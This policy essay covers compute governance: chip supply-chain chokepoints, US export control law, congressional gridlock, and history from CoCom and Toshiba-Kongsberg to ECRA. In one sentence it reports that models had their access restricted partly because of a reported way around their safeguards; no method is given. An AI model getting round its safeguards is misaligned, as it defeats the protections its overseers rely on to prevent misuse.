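# Governing AI through the chip supply chain when Congress stalls and great-power relations shift

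## What it means to govern AI through its supply chain, and what it means for a legislature to stall

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are trained and run on specialised computer chips. Only a few companies in a few countries can design these chips, manufacture them, or build the machines that make them. Governments can therefore influence AI by controlling who receives the chips and the machines. Researchers call this compute governance, "compute" meaning computing power. The United States has gone furthest with it, mostly through export controls, which are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad and to whom.

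Such limits need a legal basis, and Congress has passed few laws of any kind in recent years. Presidents have relied instead on delegated authority, which is power that Congress gave the executive in an earlier statute and that officials can use without a new vote. The next president can undo what is done this way, or the same president can trade it away in a negotiation with China. Allied governments add a further complication, because key steps of chip production take place in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and each has its own trade with China to consider. The record from the Cold War to December 2026 offers evidence on whether chip controls can take legal force while a legislature stalls and whether they survive when relations between the great powers shift.

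### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, and the dominant designer is Nvidia, a Californian company. Nvidia first built its graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images for video games, but they turned out to suit the arithmetic of neural networks. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis of Stanford University data by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, puts Nvidia's chips at 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google's at 18 percent and Amazon's at 11 percent. The remaining 4 percent or so includes chips from the Chinese company Huawei, whose share is growing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave Nvidia over 90 percent, a figure that still circulates. It counted only data-centre GPUs, which leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves,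 so the two figures don't show that Nvidia's share has fallen.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms, and for the most advanced chips that is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. The industry ranks manufacturing processes by "node", a label in nanometres where a smaller number means a more advanced process, though the labels no longer match any physical dimension. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that in 2020 TSMC did about 90 percent of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung of South Korea did the rest. Those shares are six years old, so they show how concentrated this step has been but may not be current.

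A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory solves this problem with stacks of memory chips mounted in the same package as the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate its production. A country that learned to fabricate good processors would still have to buy this memory or learn to make it. This makes the memory a separate chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut off everyone downstream.

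The narrowest chokepoint is one level further back in the supply chain, in the machines that foundries use to make chips. Foundries print circuits by lithography, which uses light to project a pattern onto a silicon wafer, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Nobody has matched the technology, in large part because it took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, but Sastry and colleagues note an argument that older machines could produce high-end chips significantly less efficiently. Other machines deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and their main suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. American Action Forum reports that the United States accounted for 41 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024,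 and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each.

Those percentages explain much of the diplomacy over export controls. No single government controls the whole equipment market, so if the United States bans a sale and the Netherlands and Japan do not, the buyer can turn to Dutch or Japanese suppliers. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States extend its controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, but using it on an ally's companies strains relations with that ally.

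At the end of the chain, data centres wire thousands of chips together. A few large cloud companies own much of this capacity and rent it out over the internet. A customer who cannot lawfully import a chip can therefore sometimes rent one in another country. This practice is called remote access, and rules written for physical goods do not easily cover it.

### Why a chip is easier to govern than a program

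Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues rated each of these, and the finished model, on four properties that matter to a regulator. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they summarise the case for governing AI through compute.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Countable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
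| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is detectable because training a leading model typically takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, and a building with the power supply, cooling and networking to run them is hard to hide. It is excludable, meaning that a supplier can keep someone from having it. A seller can decline to ship a chip and a buyer cannot copy one, whereas a dataset or an algorithm spreads easily once it is out. Chips can also be counted, and each has a measurable speed, memory capacity, and rate of communication with other chips, so an official can write a numerical threshold into a rule and a company can tell which side of it a product falls on. These thresholds can become outdated. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level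 Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a fixed number, while the computing power used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the number of suppliers in the AI chip supply chain with the number in nuclear technology, the classic case of control through supply. Each sensitive good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three.

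Enforcement is harder in practice than in principle, because although a large data centre is easy to detect, a crate of chips is not. American Action Forum attributes continued smuggling mainly to enforcers' inability to track AI chips at scale. Ansari makes the same point about the design of the controls, which assume that someone can check who is using a chip after its sale, catch diversion (moving a lawfully sold chip to a buyer who could not lawfully have received it) through third countries, and stop the use of equivalent computing power through the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of those abilities.

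Better algorithms also weaken chip controls, because they get more out of the same hardware. The American Action Forum cites the capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that a developer short of chips can adapt, and concludes that controls will slow a rival more than stop it. Chip supply may also become less concentrated. Ansari argues that the period in which concentration makes hardware-level governance workable is narrowing, while the research needed for the more ambitious schemes would take years. But the industry changes slowly, because entry barriers are high and, as Sastry and colleagues stress, supply responds sluggishly even when demand is strong.

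Governments can also control access to models to some extent. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two models made by the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities and a reported way around their safeguards. Such restrictions can work while a model stays on its maker's servers. Once someone copies or steals the model file, the model is like any other software and needs only a modest number of chips to run.

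### Denying, tracking, limiting

People who favour controlling chips often have different aims. One is denial, which means keeping advanced chips, or the means to make them, from a rival state so that its military and AI companies fall behind. Most American chip controls have pursued denial, mainly against China.

Another is tracking where chips are. Tracking can support denial by helping a government catch diversion, but a government could also track every advanced chip without refusing a sale to anyone. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would require stronger tracking of advanced chips and make chip companies report suspected misuse. Sastry and colleagues discuss a broader version, an international registry of AI chips.

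The remaining aim is to limit AI development everywhere, including in the country that imposes the limit. Belfield, for example, proposes an agreement under which only states with certified oversight of their AI developers could import the most advanced chips.

These aims can conflict. Denial gives its target a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and Sastry and colleagues list evasion and "decoupling" (the splitting of one supply chain into rival ones) among the risks of governing compute. A rival with its own supply chain would no longer face the scarcity that might draw it into an agreement on limits. A state that expects denial whatever it does also has little to gain by submitting to inspection. A measure can therefore succeed for someone who wants to stay ahead of China but fail for someone who wants to slow AI down, and arguments about whether controls "work" often mix the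 two standards.

### How a bill becomes law, and where it stops

After a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, it goes to the committee responsible for its subject. For export controls, that is normally the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate. The chair decides whether the committee takes up the bill, and most bills get no further.

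In the House, a bill that leaves committee and gets on the calendar needs a simple majority to pass. Passing a bill in the Senate is harder because members can prolong debate, and ending debate on most legislation takes 60 of 100 votes. The Senate can pass a bill more quickly by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents this. *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026), from the Colorado public radio station KUNC, reports that objections stopped the Kids Online Safety Act and other bills from passing this way in the Senate's last week before the autumn election campaign.

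The same week, a bill requiring states to consider making data-centre owners pay for added power infrastructure failed a procedural vote in the Senate, after passing the House 417 to 3. The Democrats who voted against advancing it said that it was optional and unenforceable, and it had had no Senate hearing, so the vote may not have been pure obstruction. A bill sometimes passes the House by a wide margin only because it requires little. Even a bill that gets the 60 votes needed to advance in the Senate is not yet law. A wider bill on energy permits and data-centre costs advanced by 73 votes to 25 on 9 November 2026 but still faced amendments and a vote on final passage, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

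Both chambers must approve identical text. If their versions differ, negotiators merge them in a stage called conference, which now often consists of private talks between committee leaders, and they can add or drop provisions. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Any bill still unfinished when a two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors must start again. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027.

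After the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the next House and 56 to 44 in the next Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill with only Democratic support would fall four votes short of ending debate in the Senate and eleven short of overriding a veto by President Donald Trump, who has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The main federal step on AI safety in the autumn of 2026 was a voluntary accord he signed with company chiefs in September.

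The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) gets through nearly every obstacle that stops other bills. It sets policy for the armed forces and approves their programmes, and Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s. Few members want to vote against the military, and leaders reserve time for the bill, so sponsors try to attach bills that could never win floor time alone. Two AI statutes became law this way: the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a federal office to coordinate AI research, and the Advancing American AI Act, on the government's own use of the technology. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 carried provisions on how the military and the intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. However, when the House and Senate negotiate the final text in conference, they can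 remove provisions that a committee added. At the start of December 2026, members of both parties were pressing to put stricter chip export controls into that year's bill.

### How little Congress passes, and how much of that concerns AI

By mid-October 2026 the 119th Congress had enacted 121 laws. Pew Research Center's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026) ranks that as the second-lowest total at the same stage in four decades, ahead of only the previous Congress, which had enacted 106. The average between 1987 and 2009 was 440, about twice the average since. Of the 121 laws, Pew counts 109 as substantive, using a generous definition that includes any law with some real-world effect, and 23 only overturned Biden administration regulations. Overturning a recent regulation is one of the few things Congress can do quickly, because a special procedure exempts such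 measures from the Senate's 60-vote threshold.

The count has since risen to 149. The National Archives' *119th Congress* page lists 72 public laws for the first session, and its *Public Laws* page lists 77 for the second, the latest signed on 23 November 2026. The previous Congress finished with 274, according to the television station KERO, so the 119th would need another 125 in under six weeks to match that total. Many of the late additions are small, such as one that transfers a parcel of land at Fort Bragg to North Carolina for a veterans' home.

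Counting laws is a crude way to measure a legislature, since Congress increasingly packs many measures into a few enormous acts. A single spending law accounts for 567 of the 1,126 pages enacted in the second session. Counts of AI laws need the same caution. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, and that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions inside defence or spending acts, and none of the laws gave any agency broad power to regulate AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 25 federal laws for 2016 to 2025, treating a large package as one law however many AI provisions it holds. State legislatures passed 150 in 2025 alone. For the current Congress, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial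 Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list updated on 3 August, shows one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns sexual images published without consent.

The Congressional Research Service left chips and export controls out of its study, so its figures don't cover them directly. A low enactment rate is also weaker evidence of gridlock than it seems, because members introduce many bills to make a point, without expecting them to pass. Legislative gridlock refers only to bills that have wide support and still do not become law. The chip bills fit that definition better than most. American Action Forum reviewed four of them in mid-2026, all with broad bipartisan support. One had passed the House and another had cleared a House committee. None of the four titles appears in the National Archives' list of laws up to 23 November.

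### No vote, no money, no provision

Legislatures stall in different ways, which call for different remedies. In the most familiar form, no vote takes place. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three AI proposals before the Senate in September 2026, ranging from a mandatory off-switch to a ban on superintelligence, with no timetable for a vote on any of them. Opponents don't have to defeat such bills, because bills that haven't passed expire when the Congress ends.

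A law without money is harder for outsiders to notice. Congress generally creates a programme in one statute and funds it through separate annual appropriations acts, which need not match that statute. If Congress orders officials to inspect foreign buyers of chips but funds no inspectors, the duty exists only on paper. Congress can also cancel spending it has already approved. Pew Research Center's list of notable laws from this Congress includes one that cancelled $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting.

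Conference negotiators can also remove a chip provision that one chamber approved. The larger bill then becomes law without it, and the bill's supporters claim a success. Responsibility is difficult to assign because members vote on the merged text as a whole and never on the deletion. By contrast, when the Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a major tax and spending bill on 1 July 2025, it did so in a recorded floor vote, so voters could find out where their senators stood.

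### Enacted, enforced, sustained

A chip control must be enacted, enforced and sustained to have its intended effect. It is enacted when it takes legal force, whether as a statute or as a regulation under delegated authority. It is enforced when officials apply it, and sustained when it survives changes of government, lobbying and diplomatic bargaining.

Suppose Congress passes a hypothetical Chip Ledger Act, which requires every seller of advanced chips to report each buyer's name and address. Once the president signs it, the act is enacted. The ledger is run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces controls on civilian goods with military uses. If BIS gets no money for a database, the reports go unread and the act is not enforced. If BIS gets the money and within a year fines two dealers whose listed buyers turn out to be empty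 offices, the act is enforced. Two years later, a new president who wants a trade agreement uses a waiver clause in the act to suspend reporting for a list of countries where most of the doubtful buyers are based. The act is then still law, but it has not been sustained.

A regulation would reach the first stage much sooner. BIS can write one under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the permanent statute behind its chip controls, without waiting for a committee chair or 60 senators. But a stalled Congress seldom prevents the executive from undoing its own actions, just as it seldom adds to them. In October 2023, for example, President Joe Biden issued an order that required developers to report very large training runs and cloud companies to report very large clusters of chips. Ansari takes it as proof that such reporting is administratively possible, while noting that nobody tested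 whether the reports were accurate or complete. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, fifteen months after Biden signed it. Repealing a statute would normally have taken 60 votes in the Senate, the same as passing one, though a statute with a generous waiver clause gives much less protection against reversal by the executive.

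## 1949 to 2001: export controls without a standing statute, and two attempts by Congress to write the details itself

The United States has controlled strategic exports in peacetime since 1949, when Congress passed the Export Control Act. The act let the president restrict exports of goods that were scarce at home, exports that would add significantly to a hostile country's military strength, and exports that conflicted with American foreign policy. Like every later export control statute until 2018, it had an expiry date, so Congress had to renew it periodically. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2010) lists seven renewals between 1951 and 1965, with few amendments. In 1969, as trade with the Soviet bloc became more attractive to American companies, Congress passed a less restrictive Export Administration Act, which it rewrote in 1979.

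### A committee without a treaty

American controls alone could not stop allied companies from selling similar goods to the Soviet bloc. The United States, Britain and France therefore organised the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members. Most NATO countries were soon members, and Japan joined in 1953.

CoCom was not based on a treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the members had ever written their agreement down. Members had no legal duty to take part or to obey decisions, and CoCom could not punish anyone. It worked in secret, which probably helped it survive, since close scrutiny by voters and courts at home of what they had agreed to might have forced some European governments to leave.

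CoCom's members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Most arguments concerned the industrial list, which included computers, jet engines and other civilian products with military uses. Goods in its strictest category could not go to a communist country unless CoCom granted an exception. If a French company wanted to sell such a machine to Poland, the French government took the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. Every member had to agree, so the United States could block a sale that France was willing to allow. Each government then applied the decision through its own licensing system.

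American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc. No president ever carried out the threat, and the exceptions procedure gave presidents a convenient reason not to. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East exceeded American aid, and American leverage faded, but the members stayed because they still found the committee useful.

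CoCom's embargo list grew and shrank, partly with East-West tension and partly because European members pressed for fewer controls. According to one estimate reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, the list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and then shrank to 118 by mid-1958. It stood at 149 in 1976. The United States usually argued for the strictest embargo, yet by 1978 its own exporters accounted for 500 of the 1,035 exceptions that CoCom approved. A large part of the reason was that American companies led in computers and so had the most embargoed products to sell.

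### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known failure was the Soviet Union's purchase of machines for making submarine propellers. Navies find submarines by listening for them, and a more smoothly cut propeller is quieter. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB, approached a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, which in turn approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary 50.8 percent owned by Toshiba Corporation.

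In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply the Soviet Union with four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes, and could shape a propeller 30 feet across by controlling nine axes at once. CoCom's rules barred sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model with two. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls and told its government that they were for less sophisticated machines at a civilian plant. Both governments approved the exports. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more machines, with five axes each, disguised as drilling machines. All eight went to Leningrad.

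Accounts differ on how the sales came to light. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, and eventually contacted CoCom in Paris. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the cause to the sales. Both may be true. By June 1987 the affair was a public scandal in Washington and Tokyo.

Nobody knew how much harm the US Navy had suffered, and estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. It is also unclear how much of the harm came from these eight machines. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that Norwegian police had found French, British, Italian and West German companies selling the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines fitted with Kongsberg control systems over ten years. Much of that equipment also reached military plants. CoCom's members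 agreed on a list in Paris, but enforcement depended on officials in each country, who often had little to go on except what the exporter told them.

In late June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 for an amendment to a large trade bill that would ban imports from Toshiba, including its televisions and computers. American companies that depended on Toshiba products then began to lobby against the ban (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*, 1987). President Ronald Reagan's administration also opposed it, arguing in a September 1987 statement that the underlying problem was weak national export control systems, which allied governments themselves had to strengthen, and that punishing two companies would not do this (Reagan Library, 1987).

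By then Japan had barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and tightened its export law, and Norway was preparing a new law of its own. House and Senate negotiators still voted for sanctions in the spring of 1988, despite warnings that they could sink the whole trade bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trade Bill Conferees Vote Stiff Sanctions on Toshiba* (1988). The sanctions that became law were milder than the Senate's original ban. According to the text quoted in a customs ruling, *Toshiba-Kongsberg Sanctions* (TariffLens' copy), the import ban lasted three years, covered Toshiba Machine rather than all of Toshiba's products, and exempted contracts signed before 30 June 1987. Toshiba Corporation was barred only from selling to the federal government, also for three years.

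Congress took a little over a year to get from scandal to statute, which shows that it could legislate on export controls when it had a culprit and a bill that was likely to pass. But the sanctions applied to companies that had already broken the rules. Changes in Japanese and Norwegian law made another such sale harder. Congressional anger may well have sped up those changes, though the Japanese government argued that the sanctions would set back its work.

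### From a veto to voluntary reports

CoCom's members closed it in 1994, a few years after the Soviet Union collapsed, because they could no longer agree on which countries to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in July 1996. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes Wassenaar as a voluntary arrangement that relies on openness, consultation and national restraint. The change mattered most to governments trying to stop a particular sale.

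| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The communist bloc | No named country |
| Who decides on a sale | All members, by unanimous vote | The exporting country alone |
| If one member refuses to sell | Allies consult and can block each other's sales | Another member may sell the same product |
| Reporting | Members consult before an exception | Members report most transfers twice a year, after the fact |

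American exporters and supporters of stricter controls both disliked the result. *The Export Administration Act* (Fergusson, 2003) describes machine-tool makers complaining that American licensing officials were strict about China while European and Japanese competitors faced no such limits. Supporters of stricter controls argued instead that the United States should act first and then persuade its allies.

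Wassenaar kept CoCom's rule that members must agree unanimously to change its control lists, which can prevent loosening as well as tightening. President George W. Bush (2002), in *Periodic Report on the National Emergency*, told Congress that most members wanted to remove controls on general-purpose microprocessors and drastically relax those on computers, but could not reach consensus. The same rule has since left the arrangement close to paralysed.

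### A national emergency over an expired law

The Export Administration Act expired in September 1990. The first President Bush declared its expiry a national emergency so that he could keep its regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. Congress had anticipated such a use when it wrote IEEPA.

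Congress extended the old act briefly in 1993 and 1994 while it tried to write a new one. When the second extension ran out in August 1994, President Bill Clinton, too, declared an emergency. Congress revived the act in November 2000, but only until 20 August 2001. Three days before it expired, George W. Bush declared an emergency again, and he and his successors renewed it every year until Congress passed a permanent statute, ECRA, in 2018. For all but nine months of those 24 years, American export controls on civilian goods with military uses rested on emergency powers.

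In September 2001 Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming counted 12 attempts by Congress to replace the law since 1994, according to the Congressional Record's *Export Administration Act of 2001*. The House passed a rewrite in July 1996, but a Senate committee held one hearing on it and went no further. Enzi's bill cleared the Senate Banking Committee 20 to 0 in 1999. Then the chairmen of four other committees (Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Governmental Affairs and Intelligence) placed holds on it, which are objections that keep a bill off the Senate floor.

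The most stubborn dispute was over mass-market products. Enzi's bill would have lifted controls on goods sold in large volumes to many buyers. Exporters argued that such goods were impossible to control and that American companies were losing sales to foreign ones. Opponents answered that almost anything a weapons programme might want could meet that description. Supporters pointed out that the president could override the exemption for national security, but this did not persuade enough critics.

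Enzi introduced a similar bill in 2001, and the Senate passed it by 85 votes to 14 on 6 September. The House International Relations Committee had already added 35 amendments to the companion bill. The Armed Services Committee later added more, and its version would have required the reviewing departments to agree unanimously before an exporter got a licence, in effect giving the Defense Department a veto. The Bush administration supported the Senate bill and strongly opposed the House changes. The House never voted on its bill. The attacks of 11 September must have made looser controls harder to defend, but the two chambers' bills had already diverged over the summer.

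Smaller changes also failed. In 2004 the House put two new licensing requirements into its version of the annual defence bill, one aimed at countries that had resold controlled goods to China. Neither survived negotiations with the Senate.

Almost everyone in Washington agreed that the Cold War statute needed replacing, but they disagreed about whether controls should be looser or stricter, and the result was gridlock. Emergency orders kept the old rules in force, so senators who feared looser controls and exporters who feared stricter ones could both accept the status quo. An expiry date is supposed to force Congress to decide, but this one passed with little visible effect, which probably made it easier to put off a compromise.

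The delay still had costs, most of them in enforcement. The Congressional Research Service lists several:

- Commerce Department agents lost their police powers when the act lapsed and had to be deputised as US marshals to do their work.
- Companies could be fined less. Until 2007 the maximum civil penalty under IEEPA was $50,000, against $100,000 for national security violations under the old act.
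- IEEPA had no clause keeping licence applications confidential and could not extend the old act's general bar on court review. This left the system open to legal challenge, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that the Commerce Department could still withhold licensing records.
- American officials were urging Russia, China and others to adopt stronger export control laws while the United States had let its own expire.

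Congress fixed the penalty problem in 2007 by raising IEEPA's civil maximum to $250,000 and its criminal maximum to $1 million or 20 years in prison. For individuals, these penalties were heavier than those in the lapsed statute. Licensing also continued, and in fiscal year 2008 BIS reviewed 21,213 applications, approving 84 percent and denying 1 percent. The lapse made the controls harder to enforce and easier to challenge but did not stop them, and in practice it gave the executive more freedom to decide what they should be.

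### The 2,000 MTOPS rule

While the general law was stalled, Congress twice wrote detailed export rules into the annual defence bill, the NDAA, starting with rules for computers. Officials then measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, much as they now measure AI chips by total processing performance. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS counted as high-performance and needed an export licence. The threshold rose to 1,500 in 1994, and in 1996 the Clinton administration replaced it with a system that sorted countries into four tiers.

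Tier 1 included close allies, which could buy any computer without a licence, and Tier 4 included countries such as Iran and North Korea, which could buy almost nothing. The arguments were about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Civilian buyers there could import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers could import computers of up to 2,000. The exporter had to determine which kind of buyer it had.

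This soon went wrong. The General Accounting Office (GAO, 1998), Congress's auditor, reported that Russia's nuclear weapons programme had illegally obtained 17 American computers for one of its laboratories. In another case, a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army acquired a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor without a licence. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997, the month Clinton signed the NDAA for fiscal year 1998. McLoughlin and Fergusson present that law as partly a response to a House investigation chaired by Representative Christopher Cox, but the investigation began only in 1998, so the Russian and Chinese cases are more likely to have prompted the law.

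Section 1211 of the act changed the procedure for Tier 3 as follows:

1. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS.
2. The Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and the head of the arms control agency then had ten days to object. If any of them did, the exporter needed a licence.
3. After the sale, officials had to check that the computer was where it should be and that the buyer was using it as declared.
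4. The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only by sending Congress a written justification and waiting 180 days.

The White House warned of a "bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, replied in *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* that American companies were exporting only about two such computers a week, according to the Commerce Department's own testimony. By the time of GAO's 1999 report *Export Controls*, the rule had been in force for less than two years and exporters had notified the government of 938 proposed sales, or more than nine a week. That was several times the Wisconsin Project's figure, but hardly enough to overwhelm four departments.

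Checking the computers after sale was harder. GAO found that officials had completed 104 checks, all favourable, and had 286 still to do, nearly two-thirds of them in China. One unfinished check had already revealed the possible diversion of two computers to a military user. China allowed no such inspections before 1998 and still controlled access afterwards. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700 checks, some on computers no longer fast enough to be controlled. A Commerce official testified that Chinese authorities had refused access to some advanced machines.

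Meanwhile the speed of ordinary computers kept climbing, and the thresholds followed.

| Announced | Tier 3 sales needed a licence above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The level that triggered the ten-day notice also rose, to 6,500 in February 2000 and 12,500 that August. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the figure Congress had written into the law. A single new Intel processor, the Itanium, reportedly prompted the last increase in the table. A popular server with 32 Itaniums reached exactly 190,000 MTOPS.

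It is less clear whether the government could have enforced a lower threshold. GAO concluded in 1998 that Tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, which weakened the industry's claim that American controls merely gave sales to competitors. But buyers could link many permitted machines together, as the Cox committee found Chinese users doing, and several studies concluded that this had made MTOPS a poor measure. Linking processors could be slow, however. Andrew Grove, the head of Intel, said a large team had needed two and a half years to combine 9,000 of them into one system.

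GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the president's justification to Congress for the July 1999 threshold increase did not fully meet the requirements of section 1211, but the new thresholds still took effect in February 2000. Later that year, Congress cut the waiting period from 180 days to 60.

The statute still constrained the executive. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls but had to keep them because of section 1211, and he urged the incoming administration to seek its repeal. A repeal attempt failed in the House in May 2003, by 207 votes to 217. Section 1211 remained law but by then applied to far fewer machines. According to the Congressional Research Service, exporters filed more than 11,000 licence applications for computer equipment in 1993 and 14 in 2003. Some of that fall came before the 1997 law, when the administration relaxed the rules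 in 1994 and 1996, but the law evidently did not reverse it.

### Satellites on the munitions list

Congress took a blunter approach to satellites. The House had set up the Cox committee because of allegations that two American satellite companies, Loral and Hughes, might have passed technology to China while launching satellites on Chinese rockets. Before the committee published its findings, Congress used the NDAA for fiscal year 1999 to reclassify commercial satellites as "defense articles". This moved them from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's munitions list, which otherwise covers weapons, so a television satellite bound for an allied country went through the same licensing system as a missile part. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) cites the move as a precedent for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips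 to China.

The satellite industry soon said that the change was ruining it. Fergusson cites a July 2000 press release in which the Aerospace Industries Association said State Department delays may have cost American satellite makers nearly half their business. He also cites testimony that purchasing managers at Daimler Chrysler Aerospace, a European customer, had been told to rely less on American components because licences took so long. The testimony is more useful because it describes how the law could have caused lasting damage. A foreign manufacturer that has designed American parts out of a satellite may not return to them even if licences are issued faster.

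Neither claim shows how much of the lost business was due to the law. Both come from industry representatives who were lobbying for looser rules. The press release also appeared less than two years after the transfer, a short period in a business where customers place a few very large orders. American companies could have lost some of those orders to improving foreign competitors even without the law. People who wanted stricter controls argued that some lost sales were acceptable to keep technology away from the Chinese military. But a lost sale to an allied buyer did not serve that purpose unless the buyer would have passed the technology on.

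Congress reversed the transfer in the NDAA for fiscal year 2013, fourteen years after making it. The computer restriction had eroded much faster because of how Congress drafted the two laws. Section 1211 included a procedure for raising the computer threshold, and presidents used it so often that little of the original restriction remained. The satellite provision put a whole category of products on the munitions list by statute. Officials who came to think this was a mistake could not simply move the products back, so the restriction and any harm it caused lasted much longer.

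## 2018 to 2020: Huawei, ZTE and the laws passed inside a defence bill

On 13 August 2018 President Donald Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. It contained ECRA, the permanent export control law that Congress had been trying to pass since the mid-1990s. It also contained a law on screening foreign investment and a ban on federal purchases from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. The final act left out a provision, approved by the Senate, that would have restored a ban on American sales to ZTE. Trump's administration had lifted that ban during trade talks with China.

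### A permanent export control law

ECRA went from a House committee vote in April 2018 to the president's desk in about four months. It moved quickly partly because it was in the defence bill and partly because it left BIS's existing regulations in force, so exporters had no new system to fear. Attitudes to China had also hardened since 2001, when the Senate was trying to loosen controls. Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told members that the bill closed gaps through which artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors might reach Beijing.

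Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, set out the main powers that the act gave to the executive:

- It can control exports, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, whether the seller is American or foreign.
- It must keep lists of controlled goods, and of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy.
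- It can restrict what Americans do anywhere in the world to help with certain weapons or with foreign military intelligence.
- It must identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and require a licence to send them to any country under an American arms embargo, which includes China.

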